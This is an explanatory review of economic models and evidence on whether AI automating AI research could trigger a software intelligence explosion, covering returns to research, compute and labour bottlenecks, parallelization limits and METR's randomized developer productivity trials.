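Even at an $r$ of 0.8, where the loop cannot sustain itself, algorithms would become about 6,700 times as efficient in the first year, a gain that would take eight years at the recent pace. The same gain equals nearly four years of growth in effective compute, which recently grew tenfold a year. So we cannot tell from $r$ alone whether acceleration will be modest or steep. It also depends on whether there is a large jump, which can make progress steep for a while even when $r$ is below 1. Without a jump, progress can stay modest for years even when $r$ is above 1.

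A hundredfold jump is only an illustration. Forethought's own guess is a speed-up of three to six times, with the doubling time of AI software falling from about six months to one or two. The first AI able to do all the research might need thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of expert thought. In that case, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people. The computing needed would fall as the software improved, which would spread the jump out over time.

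Forethought also works through a fizzle from this starting point. If the first doubling takes a month and $r$ is 0.7, the next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year, and then progress slows considerably. That gain equals roughly three years of algorithmic progress at the recent pace, and it would happen when AI could already do the work of its own developers.

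### How fast algorithms improve

Nobody can observe $\lambda$ and $\beta$ directly, but there is a way to estimate their ratio. When efficiency grows at a steady rate, the growth in research effort must exactly offset the growing difficulty, so $\lambda g_R=\beta g_A$, where $g_R$ and $g_A$ are the growth rates of effort and efficiency. It follows that

$$r=\frac{\lambda}{\beta}=\frac{g_A}{g_R}$$

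Researchers therefore need to know how fast algorithms have improved and how fast research effort has grown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Tadepalli, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects the main estimates of algorithmic improvement. The table converts them to yearly factors.

| Measure | Data | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute to train a language model to a fixed level | 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.7 times | 1.8–6.3 |
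| Compute to train a model to GPT-2's level | 2019–2026 | 2.5 times | None given |
| Compute to train an image classifier to a fixed level | ImageNet test | 2.5 times | 1.4–8 |
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score on science questions, leaving out cheaper chips | 2024–2025 | 3.2 times | 1.5–6.8 |
| All software improvements together | 2025 estimate by Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5 times | 2–37 |
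| All software improvements together | 2026 estimate from Epoch AI | 10 times | None given |
| Only those gains that appear at any scale of training | Old designs retrained, 2012–2023 | 1.1 times | None given |

Most of the central figures lie between 2.5 and 3.5, which is reassuring because some are based on training and one on running costs. But the ranges are wide, and the last two rows differ greatly. The figure of 1.1 comes from experiments suggesting that most past gains appear only when developers also train at a larger scale. If so, the other rows are weaker evidence of what researchers could achieve on a fixed stock of chips.

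Progress looks much faster when measured by price alone, because the price of reaching a fixed score has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, depending on the test and the score. But prices have also fallen because of cheaper chips, changes in profit margins, and small models that developers train for longer to make them cheaper to run. The 3.2 in the table excludes hardware gains, but it comes from a small set of open models over about a year and a half.

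### Published estimates of r

Economists started with the fields that have the longest records. Ege Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied computer chess, and Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) estimated $r$ for language models and computer vision. Tadepalli reports their results. Forethought reports several more from Epoch AI and adds its own results.

| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
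|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision, earlier estimate | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Epoch AI |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | None given | Epoch AI |
| Learning to play games from less data | 1.6 | None given | Epoch AI |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | None given | Epoch AI |
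| Algorithms of all kinds | About 4 | None given | Forethought |
| Leading AI laboratories | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Tadepalli |
| AI software while compute grows | None given | 1–4 | Forethought |
| AI software on fixed chips | None given | 0.5–2 | Forethought |

Most central estimates are above 1, though several ranges extend below it. The whole range for language models, the most relevant field, is above 1. This is evidence for self-sustaining acceleration, but the estimates depend heavily on what counts as research effort.

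Tadepalli divides efficiency growth of 0.92 by growth in laboratory staff of 0.86, both in logarithmic units, to get an $r$ of 1.07. About two thirds of research spending goes on compute for experiments, which has grown faster than staff. Counting this compute as part of research effort raises the growth of effort to about 1.15 and lowers $r$ to 0.8. Counting research and engineering staff across the whole sector instead, who have increased by only about 23% a year, raises $r$ to 4.4. Whether the loop fizzles or explodes therefore depends on the choice of denominator, even when the rate of algorithmic improvement is the same.

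It seems better to include experimental compute, because laboratories would be unlikely to spend so much on it if it contributed little. The sector-wide count includes many people who do nothing to advance the leading models. Both points favour the lower estimates, though neither identifies the right denominator.

Forethought's range of 1–4 is a judgement based on the measured values. It allows up to a doubling for improvements on top of better training, such as giving models tools or making them think faster, and perhaps another doubling for new abilities that efficiency figures miss. Forethought lowers the range to 0.5–2 because past progress may have needed growing compute. Researchers may have been picking the easy ideas that became available at each new scale, and they would run out of these if the number of chips stayed fixed.

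Such high values are not unusual for a technology. Davidson found an $r$ of about 7 for computing hardware over its history and about 5 for graphics chips between 2006 and 2022, though Forethought warns that these estimates may be somewhat too high. Bloom and colleagues' data on Moore's law also imply an $r$ of about 5. Hardware progress still never became explosive, because better chips, unlike better AI, did not supply more researchers.

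The value of $r$ must eventually fall, and it reaches zero at the physical limit of what a given stock of chips can do. Forethought points out that the sooner AI can automate AI research, the less time there will have been for $r$ to fall.

### How many years of progress fit into one

The equation above starts with AI that already does all the research. *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (Davidson, 2023) presented an early and influential model that also covers the approach to that point. In the model, AI can do a growing share of tasks as effective compute rises, which speeds up research on chips and software and attracts more investment. Davidson's median estimate was that about three years would separate AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks from AI able to do all of them. This estimate depended heavily on how much more effective compute the last tasks would require,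 which he had to guess. He also made it before the arrival of the coding agents that now provide some evidence about automated research.

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a model in which $r$ starts between 0.4 and 3.6 and falls as software approaches a ceiling. Davidson and Houlden placed the ceiling between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the first AI that can automate AI research. They gave about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten would. Each of these years means a year of progress at the recent pace from chips and software together, which makes the thresholds harder to reach than if they counted software progress alone.

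A ceiling six orders of magnitude up would make it impossible to fit ten years of progress into one, however high $r$ was, because six orders of magnitude are only six years of progress at the recent pace. A ceiling sixteen orders of magnitude up would leave plenty of room, but $r$ would still have to stay above 1 for long enough.

This is also the least certain part of the model. In a comment on their work, one of them explained that the estimate for improvements beyond the human brain came from interviews about what might be possible and how large the gains could be. The commenter conceded that the true uncertainty is much wider than the model's range, and that a wider range would put more weight on very dramatic explosions. The 20% may therefore be too low, though nobody has better evidence for calculating a replacement.

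Training time could also slow progress in the first year, unless developers use some of the efficiency gains to shorten training runs. In Forethought's example, algorithms become 30 times as efficient, so a company can train a model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. If the first run took two months and each later run took a third as long as the one before, all the runs together would take three months. Forethought therefore expects training to delay an explosion but not prevent it.

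This works best when $r$ is high. A thirtyfold gain is about five doublings, which at an $r$ of 1.2 and a $\lambda$ of 0.6 would take over four months even if the first doubling took only one month. With smaller gains in each round, developers could shorten the next training run by less, so training time would add the most delay in cases where progress was already close to modest.

### The strength of the loop in 2026

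The estimates above describe what would happen after AI took over the research. Cunningham and colleagues, whose lead author works at METR, asked instead whether the feedback loop that already exists is strong enough to sustain itself. They drop the assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency doubles research effort and follow the loop one step at a time. Better algorithms make models more capable, more capable models add to research effort, and more effort produces better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

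$$r\times x\times c>1$$

Here $c$ is how strongly capability responds to algorithmic efficiency, and $x$ is how strongly research effort responds to capability. In the simpler model, effort grows in proportion to efficiency, so $x\times c$ equals 1 and the condition reduces to $r>1$.

Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They take $r$ to be 1, because algorithmic efficiency, laboratory staff and computing power have each roughly tripled every year. They put $c$ at 6.5, based on how ECI scores rise with training compute, which means that a tenfold gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 15 points. The condition becomes

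$$1\times x\times6.5>1$$

so $x$ must exceed about 0.15. Each extra ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

To estimate the actual figure, they compared Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its first coding agent. The newer model scores 16 points more. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers any faster, whereas Anthropic's engineers reported a fourfold gain in a survey for Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is 9% per point:

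$$4^{1/16}\approx1.09$$

By this estimate, the loop was a little under 60% as strong as the threshold requires. To reach the threshold over those 16 points, AI would have had to raise research effort about twelvefold.

Cunningham and colleagues call the fourfold figure very likely an overestimate, since it comes from engineers judging their own productivity. It also covers only the gain on people's tasks, while research output depends on experiments too. METR's survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4% per point. The calculation also combines a survey gain for one model with the score of a different model.

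The estimate could also be too low, because the 9% is an average and the effect has probably been growing. If it rose steadily from zero over those 16 points, it would have reached about 17% by the end, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues say the returns are likely to be increasing, so their model does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

The result also depends on $r$ being close to 1. With Ho and Whitfill's figure of 1.89 for language models, the threshold falls to about 8% per point, and the fourfold gain would be just enough. With an $r$ of 0.8, the threshold rises to about 19%. If the true gain was only twofold, the loop would sustain itself only if $r$ were above 3.5. The calculation is decent evidence that the loop was too weak on average to sustain itself between early 2025 and mid-2026, but poor evidence about how far it is from the threshold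 now.

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to find $x$ that doesn't rely on surveys. They multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI researchers by a measure of how much one ECI point improves each of them. Studies from 2023 put that improvement at roughly 0.15 to 0.3, meaning that one point is worth about as much as 16 to 35% more copies. For $x$ to exceed 0.15, laboratories would need to spend more than half of their research budgets on running AI researchers at the high end of that range, and practically all of them at the low end. No laboratory has published its share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is still low, although OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

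This method gives a check on full automation. If all research spending went to AI researchers and $r$ were 1, the strength of the loop would be between about 1 and 2. That is close to Forethought's range for fixed chips, although the two methods use different data. But if experiments still took two thirds of the budget, the strength would be between about 0.3 and 0.65, and progress would not sustain itself.

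The main calculation leaves out other feedback loops that might make up the difference. When a model costs less to run, more copies of it can do AI research, even if no copy becomes more capable. Cunningham and colleagues show that this loop adds to the first and could push the total over the threshold. They think it is weak at present, because AI agents in a METR test quickly found inexpensive improvements and then gained little from further spending.

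In a slower feedback loop, more capable AI brings in revenue and investment, which pay for more chips and data. This loop could accelerate progress even when software alone could not, but the result would not be a software intelligence explosion. The loop also depends on people continuing to allow the growth. Cunningham and colleagues cite reports that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

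### Growth spurts and narrow acceleration

A loop that passes the threshold may not stay above it. AI will be better at improving some parts of model training than others, and Cunningham and colleagues show how this could produce a temporary speedup. Suppose training consists of two processes that each account for half the cost, and AI can improve only one of them. Progress may speed up for a while, but even if AI makes that process free, the total cost only halves. If that process accounted for 90% of the cost, the total could fall at most tenfold.

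Some parts of training also have limited room for improvement. Low-level code that already achieves half of a chip's maximum performance can become at most twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by many orders of magnitude and may still improve much further. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking a result takes few resources, such as in making a finished model run faster. Testing a new model design takes more resources, so AI may help less there.

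An early burst of progress would therefore be weak evidence of a lasting explosion. The measured strength of the feedback loop could be well above 1 during the burst, but it would fall as the parts AI wasn't improving came to account for most of the resources used. Progress would keep accelerating only if AI started improving those parts too.

AI might also get better rapidly at only the skills that improve algorithms, while its other skills advance at the old pace. Those skills are enough to keep the loop running. Cunningham and colleagues think this outcome is more likely in the near term, with fast progress in programming, mathematics and other fields where a computer can check the answer. AI might improve more slowly at work with less clear standards of success because good training data is scarcer.

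Such an explosion could bring steep gains in algorithmic efficiency, yet the AI would still be weak, since it could not replace people in most professions. The division between narrow and broad skills may not last, however. A narrow system built to improve benchmark scores might discover how to make models learn from far fewer examples or keep learning while they work, and either ability would help in almost any profession.

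## Models of bottlenecks in AI research

The simplest growth equation assumes that AI does all of AI research. Until it can, people will do part of the work, and their part limits how much faster a project can get. For example, if a project takes people 100 hours and AI can do some of it 100 times as fast, the rest still takes as long as before.

| Share of the work AI does | Hours people still need | Hours AI needs | Overall speed-up |
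|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 0.5 | 2 times |
| 67% | 33 | 0.7 | 3 times |
| 90% | 10 | 0.9 | 9 times |
| 99% | 1 | 1 | 50 times |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 100 times |

Computer engineers call this pattern Amdahl's law. The speed-up stays modest until AI does about two thirds of the work, and it becomes steep only at about 91%. Below that share, a faster AI would hardly help. At 90%, an infinitely fast AI would raise the speed-up only from 9-fold to 10-fold, because people would still need 10 hours for their part of the work.

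AI could therefore do most of the work in a laboratory while progress sped up only modestly, and the pace could then rise steeply as AI took over the last few tasks. If people always had to do one slow task, the pace would stay capped. Such a task is a bottleneck, because it limits the whole process and nothing else can replace it. Inputs can also be bottlenecks. Cunningham and colleagues list four that might run short: human labour, and the computing power to run experiments, to run AI researchers and to train new models.

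### When AI can partly make up for people

The 100-hour project assumes a fixed set of steps, but real researchers adapt. If writing code comes to take almost no time while good judgement stays scarce, a team can try twenty versions of an idea instead of thinking hard about which one to build. Economists measure this flexibility with the elasticity of substitution, σ. When σ is 0, one input can't replace another at all. When it is between 0 and 1, more of one input helps, but a shortage of the other still limits how far output can rise. When it is 1 or above, output can keep rising without limit as one input grows, even if the other stays fixed.

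Tadepalli derives the ceiling for a laboratory with a fixed human staff and unlimited AI labour. If AI can do a share $\alpha$ of the research tasks, the most research the laboratory can do, compared with what its people could do alone, is

$$(1-\alpha)^{-1/(1-\sigma)}$$

When σ is 0, this equals $1/(1-\alpha)$, the same limit as in the 100-hour project. When AI can do 90% of the tasks, the whole staff can move to the remaining 10%, which then get ten times as many people as before. At higher values of σ, the abundant work on automated tasks also partly substitutes for human work on the remaining tasks.

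| σ | Ceiling at 50% automated | At 90% | At 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.61 | 6 | 367 | About 134,000 |
| 0.83 | 59 | About 760,000 | About 580 billion |

Tadepalli sets σ to 0.61, the value in Epoch AI's GATE model of AI and the economy, which allows values from 0.17 to 0.83. Two other models of AI-driven growth use 0.5 and 0.67. All of these values are based on how machines and workers replace each other across whole economies. Nobody has measured σ for AI and human researchers.

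The larger ceilings are too high for any laboratory to get near. With 90% of tasks automated, a σ of 0.61 and AI labour worth 100 times the human staff, Tadepalli's formula gives 68 times the original research. With the same allowance for duplicated work as in the earlier examples, progress would be about 13 times as fast. With a σ of 0, the same laboratory would do ten times the research and progress would be four times as fast. The choice of σ can therefore determine whether a mostly automated laboratory produces a steep rise or one only a little above modest.

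Economists also call tasks of this kind weak links. Tadepalli says the model works almost the same way as earlier task models, including one by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026). In the subtitle of their paper on economic growth, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, they write that weak links "tame the growth explosion". Weak links should hold back a whole economy more than AI research, because an economy includes far more manual work and work with patients or customers.

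### Can better thinking replace experiments?

Experiments might be a tighter bottleneck than people, because even if AI takes over the last human tasks, every test of a new training method will still need chips. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how well research labour, by both people and AI, can replace research compute. They call this σ, as Tadepalli does, but Tadepalli's σ concerns a different pair of inputs.

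In Whitfill and Wu's model, the prospects for a software intelligence explosion, in which the stock of chips is fixed, depend heavily on σ. If σ is above 1, progress sustains itself under the usual condition that the returns to research, $r$, exceed 1. If σ is exactly 1, $r$ has to be higher, because only part of the research effort can grow. If σ is below 1, research effort hits a ceiling, and growth can keep accelerating only if new ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible because it would mean a fixed team of human researchers was enough for an explosion.

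They estimated σ from the way four companies (OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek) responded to prices between 2014 and 2024. Each of their 27 observations covers one company in one year. The equation is

$$\ln\frac{K}{H}=\sigma\ln\frac{w}{p}+\text{constant}$$

where $K$ is research compute, $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ is the wage and $p$ is the rental price of computing. If computing gets 1% cheaper relative to wages and companies respond by using more than 1% more of it per employee, σ is above 1.

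This gave a σ of 2.58, so labour and compute looked like good substitutes. But leading models had grown enormously over the same period, and useful experiments may need more compute as models grow. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version that replaced total compute with the number of experiments that could be run near the scale of the leading models, and it gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra thinking can't replace experiments at all.

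A simplified example shows how the same data can support both answers. Suppose wages stay constant, computing becomes ten times cheaper, and leading models come to need 100 times as much of it. A laboratory responds by using 100 times as much research compute per employee. In raw computing, the price fell tenfold and use per employee rose 100-fold, which implies a σ of 2. But a full-scale experiment now costs ten times as much, and the laboratory still runs just as many per employee, which implies a σ of 0.

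Neither estimate is strong. Whitfill and Wu had one report of how OpenAI divided its computing in 2024, with research getting a third as much as training, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This assumption keeps the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate has better data behind it, but adding the size of training runs to the equation changed the answer, which shouldn't have happened if raw computing were the right measure. The first estimate also fell to 0.89, just below the dividing line, when they calculated the price of computing another way. They call their alternative results qualitatively similar, but that seems too generous a description of this one.

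*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) works through the case where σ is exactly 1. Two thirds of research spending goes on compute, which in a competitive market indicates how much research output depends on it. Only the remaining third can grow with the number of AI researchers, so the effective returns are a third of the measured ones. The central estimate for language models falls from 1.89 to about 0.63, and all the other estimates also end up below 1. Self-sustaining acceleration with a fixed supply of chips would therefore require either much higher returns than those measured or a σ above 1.

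### How high the compute ceiling is

A σ below 1 puts a ceiling on the pace of progress, but that ceiling could be far above the current pace. Epoch AI argued that it was low, citing an estimate that σ is about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It said that this much dependence on a fixed input would end a software explosion before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) reconstructs the argument and replies to it. If labour and compute have equal weight, the fastest possible progress with unlimited AI labour and fixed compute, as a multiple of today's pace, is

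$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| σ between labour and compute | Fastest possible progress |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's pace |
| 0.67 | 4 times |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | About 100 times |
| 0.91 | About 1,000 times |
| 1 | No limit |

Economists' estimates for other industries range from roughly 0.45 to 0.87, which implies anything from a modest ceiling on the speed-up to a very high one. Forethought doubts that these estimates apply to AI research. They typically come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AIs doing research would become smarter and faster as well as more numerous. Forethought cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if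 every researcher at a company were as good as its best one.

Estimates of σ also tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because businesses need time to adapt their methods to a new mix of inputs. A factory may take years to reorganise around many new workers. Forethought suggests that fast-thinking AI systems could reorganise AI research in days or weeks, for example by designing better experiments, stopping unpromising ones early and testing more ideas on small models.

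Much of this depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Forethought points out that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing, so the number of near-full-scale experiments anyone can run has fallen over the past decade. If such experiments were an essential input, algorithmic progress should have slowed down, but it didn't. This is a good argument against a σ of 0. It doesn't show that small experiments will suffice from now on, because researchers kept getting access to larger scales, which may have revealed new ideas. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) reports research suggesting that the algorithmic improvements that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and validate.

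Forethought concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. It chose the lower figure mainly because it considers a maximum pace below about 30 times today's implausible, so anyone who expects a lower maximum has little reason to accept the range. Forethought also expects values within the range to give similar results until AI labour is about 100,000 times human labour, but the formula behind the table gives a larger difference. With 1,000 times as much labour, progress is 32 times as fast at a σ of 1 and about 10 times as fast at 0.83, which is only just steep.

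Despite these replies, Forethought takes the bottleneck seriously. It gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 within a year. At the recent pace of tenfold a year, a 100,000-fold increase would take about five years, so even such a speedup would count as intermediate by the convention used here.

### Tadepalli's two conditions

Tadepalli returns to the bottleneck of human labour and asks whether recent trends are fast enough to overcome it. In the model, the human staff and the chips that run AI researchers are both fixed. AI can improve in capability (the share of research tasks it can do) or in efficiency (how much work it does on those tasks per unit of compute).

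Neither improvement is enough alone. If only efficiency rises, AI needs less and less compute for the tasks it can already do, but people still have to do the others, and research approaches the ceiling described above. If only capability rises, the same chips have to cover more tasks. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers and chips that do the work of another 9,000 could never do more than ten times as much research as its researchers did alone, even if AI learned to do every task. In the long run, the slower of the two improvements determines how quickly research speeds up.

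Tadepalli expresses each condition as a ratio that must exceed 1. For efficiency, the ratio is $r_E=0.92/0.86\approx1.07$, the value given earlier for leading laboratories, so the condition is only just met.

Capability is harder to measure because nobody has a full list of AI research tasks. Tadepalli infers it from METR's time horizon, on the assumption that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it:

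$$r_C=\frac{k\,s\,g_h}{(1-\sigma)\,g_R}$$

Here $g_h$ is the growth of the horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023. The share of that growth that Tadepalli attributes to software is $s$, or 46%, and $g_R$ is the growth of research staff. How quickly the amount of work decreases as tasks get longer is measured by $k$. Tadepalli's value of 1.31 means that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still had to do. These values give an $r_C$ of 3.45, well above the threshold. Each doubling of cumulative research then raises the human-labour ceiling about 11-fold.

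We can also use $k$ to estimate how long the flat part of the opening example might last. Suppose AI can do half of all research work and the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days.

| Time from the start | Share of the work AI can do | Speed-up if AI works 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 2 times |
| 4 months | 80% | 5 times |
| 9 months | 92% | 11 times |
| 13 months | 97% | 24 times |
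| 17 months | 99% | 43 times |

On these assumptions, a laboratory would go from a modest speed-up to a steep one in under a year, which is probably too fast. A model still fails half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, and METR's tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring. Choosing a research direction may be hard for reasons that have little to do with how long it takes.

The evidence for $k$ is also limited. It comes from 96 tasks that skilled people had completed, only 15 of which took longer than four hours, and the longest took 18.5 hours. Starting the fit at one hour instead of four lowers $k$ to 0.52 and $r_C$ to about 1.4. Keeping the original $k$ but setting σ to 0 gives almost the same $r_C$. With both changes, $r_C$ falls to about 0.5 and the condition fails.

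To allow for such uncertainty, Tadepalli drew the inputs 200,000 times from ranges based on published estimates. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws. Only capability grew fast enough in 37%, only efficiency in 7%, and neither in the remaining 7%. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen and on old, noisy data. Efficiency was the slower of the two in 80% of draws, which is a more robust result.

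Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether both conditions hold, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress met both conditions, while 85% of the fastest fifth did. The baseline is a weighted average of four measures, with half the weight on the falling cost of running open models. That measure alone would give an $r_E$ of about 1.4, and the lowest of the four would give about 0.1. Lowering efficiency returns by about 6% from the baseline would stop the explosion.

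The value of σ accounts for just 2% of the uncertainty, even though it changes the ceiling so much, because it affects only $r_C$, which is usually high enough anyway. The model also leaves out the computing needed for training and experiments, where a low σ might limit progress most. If σ is 1 for labour and compute, Ho and Whitfill's adjustment applies and would cut the lower estimate of 0.8, which counts compute as a research input, to about 0.27. Tadepalli's result therefore supports the claim that human labour need not stop a software explosion more strongly than the claim that one could happen on a fixed stock of chips.

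Two other omissions could make the model too pessimistic. It assumes people always keep some of the tasks, so it can't describe fully automated research. And if AI became far better than any person at choosing what to investigate, the model would count this only as greater efficiency on that one task.

### Steps that have to wait for each other

Even a laboratory with unlimited AI labour and plenty of chips would need time to run experiments. The standard growth equation leaves out this limit, so enough researchers can make any amount of progress in any period. By the earlier figures, a trillionfold increase in effort would make algorithms double in efficiency about once a second, but most experiments take longer than that to produce a result.

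*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) proposes a limit on how much research effort a field can use at once. A second identical factory doubles robot production, but a second team that writes the same paper as the first adds nothing. Extra researchers help only if someone can divide the work into different useful parts and combine the results.

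Some of the delay comes from experiments. Training a model takes many steps, and each uses the result of the one before, so more chips let a laboratory train more models at once but don't let it run one model's steps in parallel. Faster chips would shorten training, as would algorithms that need fewer steps. Forethought argues that efficiency gains would offset such delays by continuing to shorten training runs. This is plausible for gains that remove steps, but a method that uses fewer chips for each step without making it faster wouldn't save much time.

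Coordination is the other difficulty. A million AI researchers would have to avoid duplicating each other's plans, learn from each other's results and fit their work together. Trammell expects them to be much easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with the same knowledge and share code and logs immediately. This could cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers a project can use. But copies of one model share its biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than an Einstein and a Bohr.

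Progress after the jump depends on how fast the methods for dividing and combining work improve. If they keep up with the number of AI researchers, the usual growth equation still applies. If they improve more slowly than the number of researchers grows but faster than the technology itself, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough for steady exponential growth, automation speeds up progress once and then the acceleration ends. Trammell doesn't estimate which case is most likely, and hardly anyone has studied the question.

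*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* examines the delay between an improvement in AI and the time when it starts to speed up research. The model has a reproduction number, $R$, which works like the one for an epidemic. It compares the research gain from an improvement with the growing difficulty of further progress, and counts only the part of the gain that survives review, testing and integration into the next system. Above 1, improvements build on each other from one development cycle to the next. However much effort goes into research, the effect of a small improvement can't grow faster than

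$$\frac{\ln R}{\tau}$$

where $\tau$ is the length of the cycle. In other words, it can multiply by $R$ at most once per cycle. With an $R$ of 2 and a six-month cycle, that is fourfold a year. With a one-month cycle it would be about 4,000-fold, so shortening the cycle could matter more than adding researchers.

The paper works through several scenarios with a six-month cycle. They differ only in how strongly better AI speeds up research.

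| Strength of the feedback | Years until AGI | Years from AGI to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 8 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These results are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the strength of the feedback or how fast the research gets harder. But they show that a fixed delay need not prevent a very fast takeoff. In the last row, AI goes from AGI to superintelligence in less time than one cycle takes. This can happen because improvements arrive continuously in the model, so the large gains of the previous six months take effect one after another. A laboratory that released one new system every six months couldn't reach superintelligence this way.

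In the scenarios, progress can also speed up greatly without self-sustaining growth. At a feedback strength of 0.5, $R$ never reaches 1, yet superintelligence arrives 22 years earlier than with no feedback. At a strength of 3, $R$ rises slightly above 1 and falls back before AGI, but the gap from AGI to superintelligence still shrinks from 72 years to 12.

Limited hardware could lengthen these intervals. One version of the model assumes that superintelligence needs 100 times as much effective compute as AGI, and that the available supply grows by about 28% a year. A laboratory with eight times the compute it needed for AGI would take about ten years to get the rest, even in the fastest scenario. If the supply grew 2.5-fold a year, as the computing power of newly sold chips has recently, the wait would be under three years.

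Better estimates of these limits would require experiments, because past data come from human teams whose labour and computing grew together. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, for a fixed time. The results would show how large a group can get before its agents mostly repeat each other's work, and whether better coordination tools raise that limit.

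## Controlled tests of AI research and of research without more compute

Experiments can change one input to research while holding the others fixed. Researchers have so far used them to measure how much AI speeds up programmers, how well AI does research by itself, and how far algorithms improve when compute doesn't grow.

### Developers with and without AI

The best-known trial is now mostly of historical interest. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 programmers do 246 tasks in mature software projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task, and the programmers who could use it mostly chose a code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but it added 19%. Afterwards they still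 believed it had cut their time by 20%, which is a good reason to discount laboratory staff's own reports of gains.

METR, which ran that trial, started a second one with newer tools in August 2025. METR (2026) reports data from 57 developers and more than 800 tasks.

| Group | Developers | Change in time when AI is allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| First trial, February–June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
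| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Cutting the time by 18% makes a developer 1.2 times as fast, and even a 38% cut makes them only 1.6 times as fast. Both of the later intervals include zero effect. METR still thinks the true gain was probably larger, because by then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

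Some developers refused to join a trial that required them to do half their tasks without AI. METR had also lowered the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off others. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

Suppose a developer has two tasks like that, and eight others that each take ten hours by hand and nine with AI. AI would cut the total time by 37%, from 120 hours to 76. If the developer keeps the two long tasks out of the trial, the trial would measure a saving of only 10%.

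More problems arose after the random assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do by hand, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the slowest of these tasks, working by hand would look faster than it was. Others did unrelated work while an agent was running, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

TFD (2026) reanalyzed the data in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* to look for larger gains. The speed-up was 6% overall, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer who gained most. These gains are all small, but no reanalysis can include the tasks that developers never submitted.

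METR is considering several new designs. Giving everyone the same fixed tasks would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the tasks would be less like their usual work. Assigning each developer to work entirely with or entirely without AI would also reduce bias from their choice of tasks, but more people would probably refuse to take part. The second trial gives a likely lower bound on how much AI sped up ordinary programming in late 2025. It is weak evidence about AI research in 2026, which involved different work and better tools.

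### Research tasks with a fixed score

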